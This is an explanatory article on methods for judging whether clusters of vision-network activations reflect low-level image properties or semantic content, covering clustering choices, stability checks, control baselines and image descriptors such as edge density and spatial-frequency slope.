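# Testing whether clusters of neural network features reflect low-level visual or semantic structure

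## What it means for a cluster to be low-level or semantic

An artificial neural network that processes images turns each picture into a long list of numbers. To study what a network has learned, researchers often collect these lists for thousands of pictures, group the pictures with similar lists, and examine the resulting clusters. The pictures in a cluster usually share a look, such as a colour or texture, or show the same kind of thing. Very often they do both, and then a glance at the cluster does not reveal which similarity produced it. Neuroscientists have long faced the same problem with recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys and humans.

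Suppose a cluster contains photographs of a fern, a lawn, a head of lettuce, a pot of basil and an ivy-covered wall. Most people would label it "green plants", but that label combines three possible explanations. The photographs might be grouped by colour, since they are mostly green; by texture, since they are full of small overlapping leaves; or by subject, since they all show plants. These explanations fit the five photographs equally well but make different predictions about other pictures. If the cluster is based on colour, it should include the green cloth of a billiard table and exclude a black-and-white photograph of the fern. If it is based on leafy texture, it should include the black-and-white fern and exclude a bare oak in winter. If it is based on plants as a kind of thing, it should include the oak and exclude the billiard table.

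Real networks produce groupings like this one. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) analysed VGG-16, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They describe one of the groupings they extracted as "green and organic", which mixes visual and semantic properties. Others, such as "green" and "round", were purely visual.

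### What gets grouped

A network is a stack of layers. The first layer computes numbers from the pixels, and later layers compute numbers from the output of earlier ones. A *unit* is a component of the network whose output researchers can record across many images, and its *activation* is the number it outputs for a given image. A unit may be a single neuron, a channel, or a latent of a sparse autoencoder. In a convolutional network, a channel applies one small filter at every position in the image. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that represents a layer's activations using a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. All of a layer's activations for an image form that image's *activation vector*.

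Stacking the rows for many images gives a table with one row per image and one column per unit. *Object Recognition in Inferotemporal Cortex* (Tanaka, 2017) describes such a table, containing the responses of 674 cells to 1,084 pictures of objects. The cells were in the last stage of the object-recognition pathway in two monkeys, and the recordings took several months. Earlier studies of individual cells had traced their selectivity to moderately complex physical features. But comparing the rows showed that pictures from the same category tended to evoke similar patterns across the cells. The pattern across many units can apparently reflect category even where the responses of single units do not.

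Most clusters are groups of images with similar activation vectors. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (2022) presents a method for finding such groups, based on the idea that inputs with the same features activate a layer's units in similar ways. That is reasonable, but the shared features can be low-level, such as a shade of green, or semantic, such as being a plant. The members of a cluster can also be image patches. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) took its activation vectors from a single position in each image, so each vector mainly describes the area around that position. A cluster of foliage patches need not correspond to any cluster of whole images of plants.

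Grouping columns instead of rows gives clusters of units whose activations rise and fall on the same images. Because the members are units rather than images, one has to look at the images that activate them strongly to find out what they share.

Clusters of either sort force a yes-or-no decision, which suits some pictures badly. A kitchen with a pot of basil on the windowsill is a little bit of a plant picture. A *dimension* is a graded version of a cluster, in which every image has a *loading*, a number for how strongly it belongs, and one image can load on several dimensions at once. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, derived dimensions of this kind from people's judgments about 1,854 categories of object. The dimensions conveyed degrees of membership in a kind, of function and of perceptual attributes. Mahner, Lam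 and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, did something similar for 162 networks. For each network they converted the distance between the activation vectors of images *i* and *j* into a similarity *S*ᵢⱼ between 0 and 1, and then searched for loadings *w*, none of them negative, such that

*S*ᵢⱼ ≈ Σₖ *w*ᵢₖ *w*ⱼₖ

where *k* runs over 50 dimensions. Two images come out as similar to the extent that they load highly on the same dimensions. Because no loading is negative, one dimension cannot cancel another, and this makes it easier to interpret each on its own. The researchers then treated the resulting 8,100 dimensions as columns and sorted them into 1,059 clusters according to how closely their loadings agreed across the images. The highest-loading images of a dimension look much like the members of a cluster and raise the same question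 about what they have in common.

### Low-level properties, shape and semantic content

A *low-level property* is something a program can compute from the pixels without recognising anything in the picture. Examples are colour, contrast, edge density, texture statistics and spatial frequency, which is how finely the brightness varies across the image. A gravel path has more high spatial frequencies than a smooth wall. *Semantic content* is what the image depicts, or what the depicted thing is for. "Animal", "food" and "musical instrument" are semantic descriptions. "Musical instrument" groups a drum with a flute, even though they look very different.

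Shape falls between low-level and semantic structure. Oranges, clocks, wheels and faces are all round, but averaging their pixels won't show this, because detecting roundness requires separating the object from its background and following its outline. Roundness is therefore visual without being low-level. It isn't semantic either, because knowing that an object is round doesn't tell you whether it is edible. Karapetian, Lenders and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Investigating the temporal dynamics and modeling of mid-level feature representations in humans*. They class edges and contrast as low-level and the identity of objects, actions and scenes as high-level, and they associate the middle level with the processing of surfaces and shapes. Electrical recordings from people's scalps gave this some support. The middle-level features they tested, including depth and body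 position, were best represented roughly 100 to 250 milliseconds after a picture appeared, between the low-level and high-level features.

Artificial networks have units of this intermediate kind. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) examined a neuron in the image classifier Inception V3 that activates for elliptical shapes across many object categories. The images that activated it most formed a single cluster, so the study calls the neuron "monosemantic", which in interpretability research means that a unit or cluster responds to one recognisable thing. That thing can be a shape such as an ellipse, so a report that clusters are monosemantic is not evidence that they are semantic in the sense used here.

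The boundaries are partly a matter of convention. In *Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership, Accounts for the Structure*, Baldassi, Alemi-Neissi and colleagues (2013) tested low-level, shape-based and semantic groupings against one another in monkey cortex. They state that no rigorous or agreed definition of low-level and high-level exists. They defined their groupings by how much image processing each required, and they concede that one of their low-level properties, the ratio of an object's height to its width, could arguably count as a moderately complex shape feature. Texture is also hard to classify. Karapetian and colleagues list it among the traditional middle-level features, but texture statistics count as low-level on the definition above because computing them requires no recognition.

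Some neuroscientists go further and doubt that the distinction is useful at all. *Spatial frequency supports the emergence of categorical representations in visual cortex* attributes this doubt to evidence that brain areas once thought to represent scene categories also process simpler properties, and that signs of both kinds of processing overlap in time. This evidence is a good reason not to infer what a response represents from where or when it occurs, but it is a weaker objection to a distinction between properties of images. For example, which part of the brain responds to greenness has no bearing on whether a program can measure greenness without recognising a plant. Anyone who uses the distinction still has to say which properties they count as low-level and which as semantic.

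### Visual, semantic, both or neither

Mahner, Lam and colleagues showed people the 64 highest-loading images of a dimension and offered them four answers. "Semantic" meant that the images share an identifiable category or concept, "visual" that they share a perceptual property such as colour, texture or shape without a clear common concept, "both" that they share one of each, and "neither" that no common property is apparent. Because "visual" includes shape, a dimension for round things would get the same label as one for green things, so the answer alone does not show that a dimension is low-level.

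Raters need the option "both" because appearance and meaning often go together. Most plants are green and leafy, so a large, unbiased sample of plant photographs will share all three properties. If people had to choose between "visual" and "semantic" for such a cluster, the answer would depend on the person, since raters who disagreed with a majority verdict of "both" divided almost evenly between the other two. "Both" can mean only that the images share a look and a kind, or it can mean that the grouping depends on each, which would exclude a green cloth and a leafless oak. The raters' answers concern the first meaning, what the images have in common.

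The label "neither" has to be available because a network can respond alike to pictures that have nothing in common for a human viewer. *DUNE* (2026), a method for separating the meanings of units that have several, gives the example of a unit that activates for dogs, violins and oceans. The images that activate it most strongly would share neither appearance nor category, so a person would have to invent a theme for them. Such a group should be split. The method does this by comparing which earlier units contributed to each response, and here it should find three clusters. Other groups may not divide so clearly, because their images may share a property that people have no word for, or may share very little.

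The share of dimensions best described as neither visual nor semantic varies widely. For VGG-16, two expert raters, with a third settling their disagreements, found about 9 per cent of 70 dimensions unclear. Across the 162 networks, people chose "neither" for 78 per cent of the dimensions that recurred least from one network to another, and for only 4 per cent of those that recurred most. If raters had been offered only "visual" and "semantic", they would have mislabelled most of the least recurrent dimensions.

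### Describing the members and explaining the grouping

Three claims about a cluster are easy to confuse: its members look alike, its members have similar meanings, and the network groups them because of one of these similarities. The first two describe the members, while the third is causal and predicts what would happen if an image changed. For example, if the network groups the plant images by colour, removing the green from the fern image and changing nothing else would move it out of the cluster.

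Visual similarity does not always match similarity in meaning. *A data driven approach to understanding the organization of high-level visual cortex*, a brain-imaging study, sorted photographs of scenes by their image properties and obtained clusters that did not correspond to the usual scene categories. Scene-selective regions of the human brain still responded to these clusters with distinct patterns, so visual resemblance was enough to organise the responses there without a shared category.

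An accurate description of a cluster's members may not explain why the network groups them. The polytope study clustered activations from InceptionV1, another image classifier, and reported that most of the clusters had a single meaning, with some corresponding to specific types of animal. It argued that a network transforms nearby activations in similar ways, and that activations transformed similarly probably "mean" similar things. The animal labels may describe the members accurately, but animals of one type also share a coat and a colour range, and often a background. A network that transforms two pictures alike because of the fur fits the argument as well as one that has a category for the animal. The study didn't need to distinguish these cases, because it tested whether small regions of activation space contain one thing or several. Citing it as proof that the network groups images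 by species would claim more than it tested.

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues asked whether the dimensions of VGG-16 truly reflect the properties people saw in them or only appear to. The strongest images for one dimension suggested that it was semantic and related to animals. But when the researchers compared it with the closest dimension derived from human judgments, they found that some pictures of animals had very low loadings in the network, while cages, mesh and various natural objects had high ones. Cages and mesh have a fine repetitive texture, and cages also appear in photographs of animals. Either fact might explain their high loadings, and the top images alone are not enough to tell which.

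A cluster is semantic if its membership follows meaning across changes of appearance. It doesn't have to be independent of all visual information. No cluster could be, because a vision network receives only pixels and every cluster in it is some function of them. Much the same is true of human vision. *Scene content is predominantly conveyed by high spatial frequencies*, a study of scene-selective cortex, starts from the premise that everything the visual system processes begins as contrasts, colours, orientations and spatial frequencies, and that the brain has to compute a scene's category from these. The plant cluster would count as semantic if it kept the black-and-white fern, included the bare oak and perhaps a pencil drawing of a daisy, and excluded the billiard cloth. A cluster may hold together when colour is removed but not when the leaves are, so the verdict depends on which changes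 have been tested.

Similarity measurements can test the descriptive claims. A program can compare the members' colours or edges with those of other images, and category labels can show whether the members depict related things. People can check both claims faster by looking at the images, and can notice resemblances that nobody thought to measure, but inspection gives only a hint of why the network grouped the images. The most direct evidence for that comes from altering images. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues noted that visual properties naturally occur together, so they changed the colour, shape or background of a picture and recorded which dimensions rose or fell.

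## Forming the clusters and checking that they are stable

To form clusters, a researcher picks a layer, turns each image's activations into a vector, chooses a way to measure the distance between vectors and runs an algorithm that groups nearby ones. These choices affect whether the clusters are more likely to be low-level or semantic, so two people studying the same network with the same photographs could disagree about whether it groups them by colour or by subject.

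### The layer

In *DualToken*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared two layers of SigLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. They sorted the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, into 1,000 clusters twice, once by their layer 6 activations and once by their layer 26 activations. The layer 6 clusters grouped images by colour and texture. One contained grid-like patterns such as window screens, another scaly textures, and others mainly red or mainly blue pictures. The layer 26 clusters grouped images by what they showed. Only the layer changed between the two runs, so the difference must come from the layer. But the study illustrates this difference with example clusters, so it doesn't establish how many of the 1,000 at each layer fit the pattern.

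Mahner, Lam and colleagues measured the change. Their main analysis used the penultimate layer of each network, the last one before the output. They repeated it a tenth, half and nine tenths of the way from the input to that layer, and had people apply the four labels to representative dimensions from each depth. The raters labelled 3 per cent of these dimensions as semantic and 14 per cent as both at the earliest depth, and 19 per cent as semantic at the penultimate layer. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues saw the same trend in VGG-16, where visual properties dominated even more strongly in the convolutional layers than in the penultimate one.

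The semantic share within a typical network is probably higher than 19 per cent. The raters saw one representative from each group of similar dimensions, so a dimension found in a hundred networks counts the same as a dimension found in only one. Widely shared dimensions are more often semantic, as the last part of this section explains.

*Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* followed pictures that three classifiers identified as the indigo bunting, a small blue bird, through the networks' layers. In one of them, Inception V3, the pictures first fell into a cluster with uniform backgrounds, then into one of blue birds, and finally into one of indigo buntings. A cluster from an early layer can still look semantic. In a small network trained on tiny photographs, the study found a cluster in the first convolutional layer that it describes in one place as "animals" and in another as brown and white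 animals. That layer applies small filters directly to the pixels, so it could have grouped the pictures by their brown and white patches but could hardly have grouped them as animals.

Early layers also yielded fewer clusters in that study, and those clusters were harder to interpret. The researchers suggest that photographs of dogs may share a few high-level features, such as fur and a snout, but differ in their lines and background colours, so an early layer would not place them close together. They recommend that anyone interested in low-level clusters add pictures with uniform colours and simple patterns. If an early layer produces no colour clusters from ordinary photographs, the reason may be that few of the photographs share a colour but little else.

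### Pooling over positions

A convolutional layer outputs a grid of numbers for each channel, one for every position in the image. Keeping the entire grid makes the vector depend on where things are. A dog on the left of a picture and the same dog on the right activate the same channels at different positions, so the two vectors can be far apart. Clusters then tend to follow the composition of the picture. For this reason, *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* removes location before clustering. When the researchers left location in, they found fewer clusters, and most of those also appeared when they took it out.

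Researchers usually remove location by averaging each channel over all positions. SigLIP, for example, produces 1,152 numbers at each of 729 positions, and Song and colleagues averaged these into one vector of 1,152 numbers per image. An average measures how much of a feature the picture contains, so textures, colours and backgrounds that cover a large area dominate it, and a small object contributes little. Averaging also loses the arrangement of the parts, which matters for shape. Taking the maximum instead records the strongest response anywhere in the picture, so a bird in the corner can count as much as one that fills the frame.

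This choice can change what a cluster seems to represent. In an early layer of Inception V3, taking the maximum produced one cluster that mixed pictures on an artificial white background with pictures that merely contained a white area. Averaging separated the artificial backgrounds from the rest but spread them over three clusters. Using both the average and the standard deviation, which measures how unevenly a channel responds across the picture, put most of the artificial backgrounds in a single cluster. Someone who saw only the first result might conclude that the layer responds to whiteness. The last result suggests something more specific, although a plain white background is still a low-level property.

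Keeping the activations at just one position, as the polytope study did, favours local texture in early layers. The effect is weaker in late layers because each position there draws on a large part of the image.

Pooling similarly affects clusters of units. InceptionV1 contains families of related features, such as units that detect curves at different orientations. A round object has curves of every orientation somewhere along its outline, so after pooling, all the curve units should be active on pictures of round things, and clustering should tend to group them. If the units are compared position by position, clustering should separate them, because an outline bends in only one direction at each point. NeuroCartography, a system that *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* discusses as related work, groups units by their activation maps, which retain position.

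### Normalising and measuring distance

Units differ in how large their activations get. Suppose that one unit ranges from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 10, and that two images differ by a tenth of the range on each. In a squared distance, the first unit then contributes 0.01 and the second contributes 1, a hundred times as much. If the units with the largest ranges respond to colour, the clusters will mostly follow colour. A unit's range doesn't reliably indicate its importance, because the next layer can scale the activations up or down through its weights.

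*Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* handles this by dividing each unit's activations by the largest absolute value that the unit reaches on any image:

*â*ᵢᵤ = *a*ᵢᵤ / maxⱼ |*a*ⱼᵤ|

Here *a*ᵢᵤ is the activation of unit *u* on image *i*, and *j* runs over all images. Zero stays at zero, so it still usually means that the feature is absent, and positive and negative values shrink by the same factor. However, one extreme image sets the scale for the whole unit and can squeeze all its other values into a narrow band. Whether normalising favours low-level or semantic clusters depends on which units had the large ranges. It is worth clustering both with and without normalisation, because a cluster that vanishes when the units get equal weight probably depended on a few of them.

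The distance measure determines whether the overall strength of the activations affects the clusters. Euclidean (straight-line) distance depends on this strength. In an early layer, a high-contrast photograph usually produces larger activations than a faint copy of itself, so Euclidean distance may separate the two by contrast alone. Cosine similarity compares the pattern of activations across units but ignores the length of the vectors, which makes clusters based on contrast less likely. The dot product multiplies the cosine by both lengths, so an image with strong activations can appear similar to many others.

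Mahner, Lam and colleagues computed their similarities from Euclidean distance:

*S*ᵢⱼ = exp(−‖*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ‖² / 2*σ*²)

where *z*ᵢ is the activation vector of image *i* and *σ* sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If *σ* is small, only close neighbours count as similar, and close neighbours tend to share both a look and a subject. If it is large, nearly every pair counts as similar and only broad differences remain. The researchers tried eight values for each network and found that the choice involves a compromise. With a larger *σ*, their dimensions accounted for more of the similarity between images, but repeated runs agreed less, because many different sets of dimensions fitted the blurred similarities about equally well. The best balance came at 0.4 to 0.5 times the median distance between images.

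### k-means and HDBSCAN

*k*-means is the simplest common clustering algorithm. The researcher chooses a number of clusters, *k*, and the algorithm places *k* centres among the vectors, usually at random. It assigns every image to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the images assigned to it, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. This reduces the quantity

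Σᵢ ‖*a*ᵢ − *μ*₍ᵢ₎‖²

where *a*ᵢ is the vector of image *i* and *μ*₍ᵢ₎ is the centre of its cluster. The result is only the best in its neighbourhood, so different starting centres can give different clusters. Every image also has to go somewhere. A photograph that resembles none of the others still joins the nearest cluster, and some clusters may consist largely of such leftovers.

HDBSCAN looks for crowded regions instead and does not need to know the number of clusters in advance. It works roughly as follows:

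1. For each vector, find the distance to its *m*th nearest neighbour, where *m* is a small number such as five. A short distance means that the vector lies in a crowded region.
2. Replace the distance between any two vectors by the largest of three numbers: their original distance and the two neighbour distances from step 1. This pushes isolated vectors further away from everything else.
3. Join all the vectors with links of the smallest possible total length, then cut the links one at a time, longest first. The vectors fall apart into smaller and smaller groups, which form a tree.
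4. When a piece that breaks off is smaller than a chosen minimum size, treat its members as stragglers and not as a new group.
5. Select clusters from the tree, and mark every vector outside them as noise.

By default, the last step selects the groups that persist over the widest range of cuts. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* instead selected the smallest groups, at the tips of the tree, with a minimum size of five images. The researchers chose these because they found coarser clusters hard to interpret by eye. They rejected *k*-means because nobody knows beforehand how many concepts a layer contains.

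HDBSCAN leaves out images that fit no cluster, so it makes a network look more neatly organized than *k*-means does. The polytope study used HDBSCAN on InceptionV1, so its finding that most clusters had a single meaning applies only to activations in dense regions. A report should give the share of images that HDBSCAN marked as noise, because "80 per cent of clusters are semantic" means little if the clusters contain a tenth of the images. A dense region can also form for a trivial reason, such as many product photographs having the same white background.

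### Non-negative factorisation in two studies

Both *k*-means and HDBSCAN put an image in at most one cluster. A photograph of a fern might belong with green things and also with plants, and if many photographs do, these algorithms will tend to produce a single cluster of green plants. Non-negative factorisation produces graded dimensions instead, so greenness and planthood can in principle have separate dimensions, with the fern loading on both. They may still share one, as in the "green and organic" dimension of VGG-16. Two studies that used non-negative factorisation provide much of the evidence on how often vision networks group images by appearance or by meaning.

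Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues adapted the odd-one-out task from psychology to VGG-16. In this task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that fits least well with the other two. The researchers used 24,102 photographs from the THINGS database, 13 for each of 1,854 kinds of object. For any three photographs, they computed the dot product between each pair of activation vectors from the penultimate layer. They treated the pair with the largest dot product as the most similar and the third picture as the odd one out. They generated 20 million such choices and searched for non-negative loadings that predicted them, favouring solutions in which most loadings are zero. This gave 70 reproducible dimensions, which accounted for 84 per cent of the variance in similarity between images.

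The researchers simulated the network's choices because people can do the same task. They applied the same procedure to 4.7 million human judgments and obtained 68 dimensions that they could compare directly with the network's. The human dimensions were mostly semantic, while the network's were more often visual or a mixture. Since both sets came from the same task, the task is unlikely to explain the difference.

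The task may still affect how broad the dimensions are. If the researcher draws three pictures at random, fewer than two triplets in a thousand will contain two pictures of the same kind of object, so nearly every choice is between three unrelated things, such as a spoon, a horse and a sofa. This favors dimensions for broad properties, such as being an animal or being made of metal, over dimensions that distinguish kinds of dog.

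Mahner, Lam and colleagues factorised the similarities directly instead of simulating choices. They used 22,248 THINGS photographs, 12 for each kind of object, and 162 networks, of which 99 were convolutional, 51 were transformers and the rest had other designs. Some networks had been trained with category labels, others with captions and others on images alone. Activation vectors from different networks have different lengths and cannot be compared directly, but each network's activations can be used to compute a table of similarities among the same photographs. For each table, the researchers chose the loadings on 50 dimensions that reproduced the similarities with the smallest total squared error. With 12 photographs of each kind of object, they could also check whether photographs of the same kind, such as spoons, had similar loadings on a dimension, which they call category consistency.

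The researchers acknowledge that the method can miss some features because it builds similarity by adding up non-negative parts. A network may store features in a more entangled form, for example when the network represents more features than it has units. Some of the dimensions that raters found meaningless might look clearer with another method.

### The number of clusters

The number of clusters depends partly on how fine a description the researcher wants. A loose distance threshold can group underwater scenes with scuba divers, in a cluster whose members share little beyond blue water. A stricter threshold can separate them, giving one cluster an obvious subject, the diver, as well as a colour. Even though the network is the same, a rater might call the merged cluster visual and the diver cluster semantic, or both visual and semantic.

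Small clusters tend towards "both", because images that are very close agree in most respects. Ten photographs of brown dogs on grass show the same kind of animal with the same coat colour and background, whereas a thousand animals in one cluster look much less alike. A broad cluster can therefore be more informative, because if its members look very different but still depict related things, low-level similarity is a less likely explanation.

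In the SigLIP comparison, the number of clusters happened to match the number of ImageNet categories. The validation set has 50 photographs in each of 1,000 categories, so the 1,000 clusters from layer 26 could match the categories almost one for one. With only 20 clusters, the categories would have been merged into larger groups, which might have followed a habitat or a type of background. Running the clustering at several sizes shows whether the verdict depends on the number of clusters. Mahner, Lam and colleagues tried 10, 30, 50, 100 and 200 dimensions. They ranked the networks by how widely their dimensions recurred in other networks, and the ranking with 50 dimensions correlated at 0.93 or more with all the others except the one with 200. The comparison between networks was therefore robust, though the share of semantic dimensions could still change with the number of dimensions.

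The number of images has a similar effect with HDBSCAN. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* generally found more and finer clusters as the number of images increased. Comparing an early layer with a late one, or one network with another, therefore requires using the same images and settings.

### New random seeds and new images

A cluster is worth interpreting only if it reappears when the algorithm is run again. The simplest test is to repeat the algorithm with another random seed, which changes the starting point of *k*-means or of a factorisation. The clusters come out in a different order each time, so the researcher first has to match them. For ordinary clusters, a useful measure of agreement is the number of images that two matched clusters share, divided by the number that appear in either. HDBSCAN has no random starting centres, so the equivalent test is to leave out some of the images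 at random and run it again.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues ran their factorisation five times for each network. For each pair of runs, they matched the dimensions one to one to maximise total agreement, measured as the squared cosine between matched columns of loadings. Even unrelated non-negative columns overlap somewhat. To correct for this, they shuffled the images 1,000 times and measured the agreement that arose by chance. After the correction, the median score was 0.84, where 1 means perfect agreement. But scores ranged from 0.23 to nearly 1, so a few dimensions were barely reproduced when the factorisation was rerun on the same activations. People's interpretations of the top images for those dimensions tell us little about the network.

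For the main analysis, the researchers kept the run that agreed best with the other four. This is more sensible than keeping the run whose clusters look most meaningful. They also point out that new seeds vary only the factorisation. Retraining the network from scratch would probably lower the agreement.

A harder test is to cluster two halves of the images separately and see whether the same kinds of cluster appear in both. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* compared training and test images in this way. Clusters of red trucks appeared in both sets, but a cluster of night scenes appeared only in the training images. The network may respond to darkness in both sets, with too few dark images in the test set to form a cluster, so the missing cluster is weak evidence about the network. Still, anyone describing the night cluster should check it on more night scenes.

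Alternatively, the clusters can stay fixed and new images can be assigned to them. With *k*-means, each new image goes to the nearest existing centre. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues needed an extra step because their dimensions came from simulated choices and had no direct connection to the activations. They fitted a linear regression to predict each dimension's loadings from the penultimate layer, and it explained more than 75 per cent of the variance in every dimension and more than 85 per cent in most. The regression can then be used to estimate loadings for any new image, including an altered one.

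The most demanding version of this check uses a different type of image. THINGS photographs mostly show one object in the centre. Mahner, Lam and colleagues repeated their analysis on ObjectNet, whose photographs show objects in cluttered rooms and from unusual angles. Networks with widely shared dimensions on one image set mostly had them on the other, and the two rankings of networks had a correlation of 0.81. This supports the study's broad findings, but any particular dimension still needs its own check, because a cluster that depends on plain backgrounds could easily disappear in photographs of cluttered rooms.

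### Raw pixels and untrained networks

A stable cluster can still reflect only low-level visual properties of the photographs. If most pictures of plants in a collection are green, many procedures will group them together, including ones that have no representation of plants. Two useful controls are to run the same clustering on the raw pixels and on an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights.

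Mahner, Lam and colleagues ran both. For every dimension, they found its counterpart in each of the other networks, as they had done for repeated runs, and averaged the corrected agreement. They call this recurrence score universality. The table gives the average universality of dimensions from different sources.

| Source of the dimensions | Compared with | Average recurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Trained networks | Other trained networks | 0.196 |
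| Untrained networks | Trained networks | 0.047 |
| Raw pixels | Trained networks | 0.031 |
| Random noise | Trained networks | 0.030 |
| Untrained networks | Other untrained networks | 0.223 |

Dimensions from raw pixels matched those of trained networks about as poorly as random noise did, and dimensions from untrained networks matched them only slightly better. So what trained networks have in common is mostly a product of training. More surprisingly, untrained networks agreed with each other slightly more than trained networks did (last row). They all received the same photographs, and passing these through random filters was enough to produce shared dimensions. Agreement between networks therefore doesn't prove that they have learned anything, let alone categories.

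The same controls work for a single cluster. If the green plants also cluster together in the pixels or in the untrained network, a learned representation of plants isn't needed to explain the grouping, because neither has one. The trained network might still use such a representation, but the cluster alone isn't evidence that it does.

The opposite result is weaker evidence. Comparing raw pixels works well for detecting a shared colour or a bright area in the same place, but poorly for detecting texture. Two lawns have very different pixels because their blades of grass don't line up. So a texture cluster could be missing from the pixels and still be low-level. The untrained network is a better control for texture, because even random filters respond to edges and textures, and pooling makes their position irrelevant. But training also improves a network's filters for colour and texture,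 so a cluster that appears only after training may still reflect texture.

### Why recurrence across networks is a poor filter

Keeping only the clusters that recur in several networks, on the assumption that the others are quirks, would bias the test of whether clusters reflect low-level visual or semantic structure. In the study of 162 networks, people labelled 80 per cent of the dimensions that recurred most as semantic or as both semantic and visual, while "neither" was the dominant label among those that recurred least. The share of purely visual dimensions was roughly the same at every level of recurrence. Filtering by recurrence therefore raises the semantic share but barely changes the purely visual share, which makes the network look more semantic than it is.

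The discarded dimensions also affect which images the network represents as similar. Mahner, Lam and colleagues removed one dimension at a time and measured how much worse the remaining ones reproduced the similarities between images. The loss was almost unrelated to recurrence, with a median correlation of 0.08 within networks. Dimensions that appear in only one network contributed about as much as widely shared ones.

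The bias grows with depth. The correlation between a dimension's recurrence and the share of raters who saw something semantic in it rose from 0.26 at the earliest depth to 0.31, 0.48 and 0.61 at the penultimate layer. At the earliest depth, recurrence was unrelated to the purely semantic label. A researcher who filters every layer by recurrence would therefore exaggerate how much more semantic the late layers are.

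Recurrence also depends on which networks are compared. The researchers note that their collection leans towards networks built for tasks that people find useful. Many of these had learned to recognise objects, so it is not surprising that they share dimensions for kinds of object. Networks for estimating depth or removing noise might share more of the visual dimensions.

Stability within one network is a safer criterion, because it tests whether the algorithm found something definite in that network's activations. It could also introduce bias if semantic clusters are more stable than visual ones. Researchers can address this by labeling the rejected clusters too and reporting the shares of visual and semantic clusters before and after the filter.

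## Measuring shared texture, edges, colour and spatial frequency

The simplest explanation for a stable cluster is that its members look alike. Testing this requires *descriptors*, which are numbers that a program computes from an image to represent a property such as colour or edge density. If the members of the green-plants cluster are more similar in colour than randomly chosen images are, then colour is one property they share, though they may share others. But a descriptor can miss an obvious resemblance if it is a poor measure of the property or if the researcher applies it to the wrong part of the image.

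### The right patch, and descriptors chosen in advance

The researcher should crop each image to the patch that drove the unit's activation and measure only that patch, because a unit in a convolutional layer depends on a limited area of the image, its *receptive field*. For example, one of the strongest images for a unit that responds to wire mesh might show a football match with a fence in the corner. Descriptors computed on the whole photograph would mostly describe the green pitch, so the members of a mesh cluster might appear to have nothing in common, or even to share a green colour if many fences in the collection stand next to grass.

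For a single unit, the relevant area is the patch around the position where the unit is most active. If the researcher clustered images by their activations averaged over positions, the dot product between an image's vector and the cluster's centre is the average of the dot products at each position, so the position that contributed most is easy to find. The relevant area is harder to locate in late layers, and in transformers, where every position can draw on the whole image. One way to find it is to cover small parts of the image in turn and record where covering reduces the activation most.

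Cropping affects the measurements because many descriptors depend on image size. In *A toolbox for calculating quantitative image properties in aesthetics research*, Redies, Bartho and colleagues (2025) describe software that computes 43 image properties and recommend images at least 1,024 pixels long. A patch from a network's input may be only 50 pixels wide. Enlarging it adds no detail, and taking the same patch from the original photograph would include detail that the network never received. It is better to measure patches at the size the network received them and compare them only with patches of the same size.

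The researcher should also choose the descriptors before looking at the cluster's members. Someone who notices diagonal stripes in a cluster and then measures them will almost certainly find them, but would have measured something else if something else had stood out. With 50 unrelated descriptors and a 5 per cent threshold, a random group of images would pass on two or three of them on average. If the members suggest a property that nobody planned to measure, the researcher can choose the descriptor using half of the members and test it on the other half.

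### Edge density

The Canny detector is the usual way to find edges. It blurs the image slightly to suppress noise and computes how steeply the brightness changes at each pixel. It then thins each edge to a line by keeping only the pixels where the change is steepest. Finally, it applies two thresholds. Pixels above the higher one count as edges, and pixels between the two count only if they are connected to an edge pixel. Edge density is the share of pixels that the detector marks as edges. It is high for a gravel path and near zero for a clear sky.

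Edge density leaves out the direction and arrangement of the edges, so a brick wall and a lawn could have the same value. It also depends on the detector's thresholds, because a faint edge just above the threshold counts as much as the outline of a black cat on snow, while a slightly fainter one doesn't count. The detector normally works on a greyscale image, so it can miss a boundary between two colours of equal brightness.

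The toolbox instead computes edge density by adding up the responses of filters for 24 edge directions. This avoids the all-or-nothing threshold, but as Redies and colleagues point out, the sum depends on both the number of edges and their contrast. A foggy photograph of a forest could therefore get the same value as a sharp photograph of a few fence posts.

### Spatial frequency and orientation

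A Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of brightness waves. Each wave has a spatial frequency, an orientation, an amplitude and a phase, which sets where its crests fall. The *power spectrum* gives the squared amplitude at every frequency and orientation. Broad shading contributes power at low frequencies, and fine detail at high frequencies.

To summarise the spectrum in one number, researchers average it over all orientations, plot the logarithm of the amplitude against the logarithm of the frequency, and fit a straight line. For photographs of nature the line usually fits well, which means that

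*A*(*f*) ≈ *c* · *f* ^*α*

where *A* is the amplitude at frequency *f*, *c* is a constant and *α* is the *spectral slope*. Redies and colleagues give a typical range of −0.8 to −1.5 for natural scenes, with a peak at −1.2. If the plot shows power instead of amplitude, the slope doubles to about −2.4, so a report has to specify which one it used. A steeper slope means relatively more low frequencies, as *Aesthetic Image Statistics Vary with Artistic Genre* notes in describing the same calculation. A blurred photograph therefore has a steeper slope than a sharp one.

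Averaging over orientations discards direction, so vertical and horizontal stripes of the same width have the same slope. Dividing the spectrum into wedges and adding up the power in each keeps this information. The slope can also miss a regular pattern, such as the mesh that loaded highly on VGG-16's apparent animal dimension. Mesh concentrates power at a few frequencies, which creates peaks above the fitted line but may barely change its slope. The average squared deviation from the line, which the toolbox also computes, would detect these peaks.

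Measures based only on power don't capture where things are in the image, because the phases carry that information. Two images with the same power spectrum can therefore look completely different.

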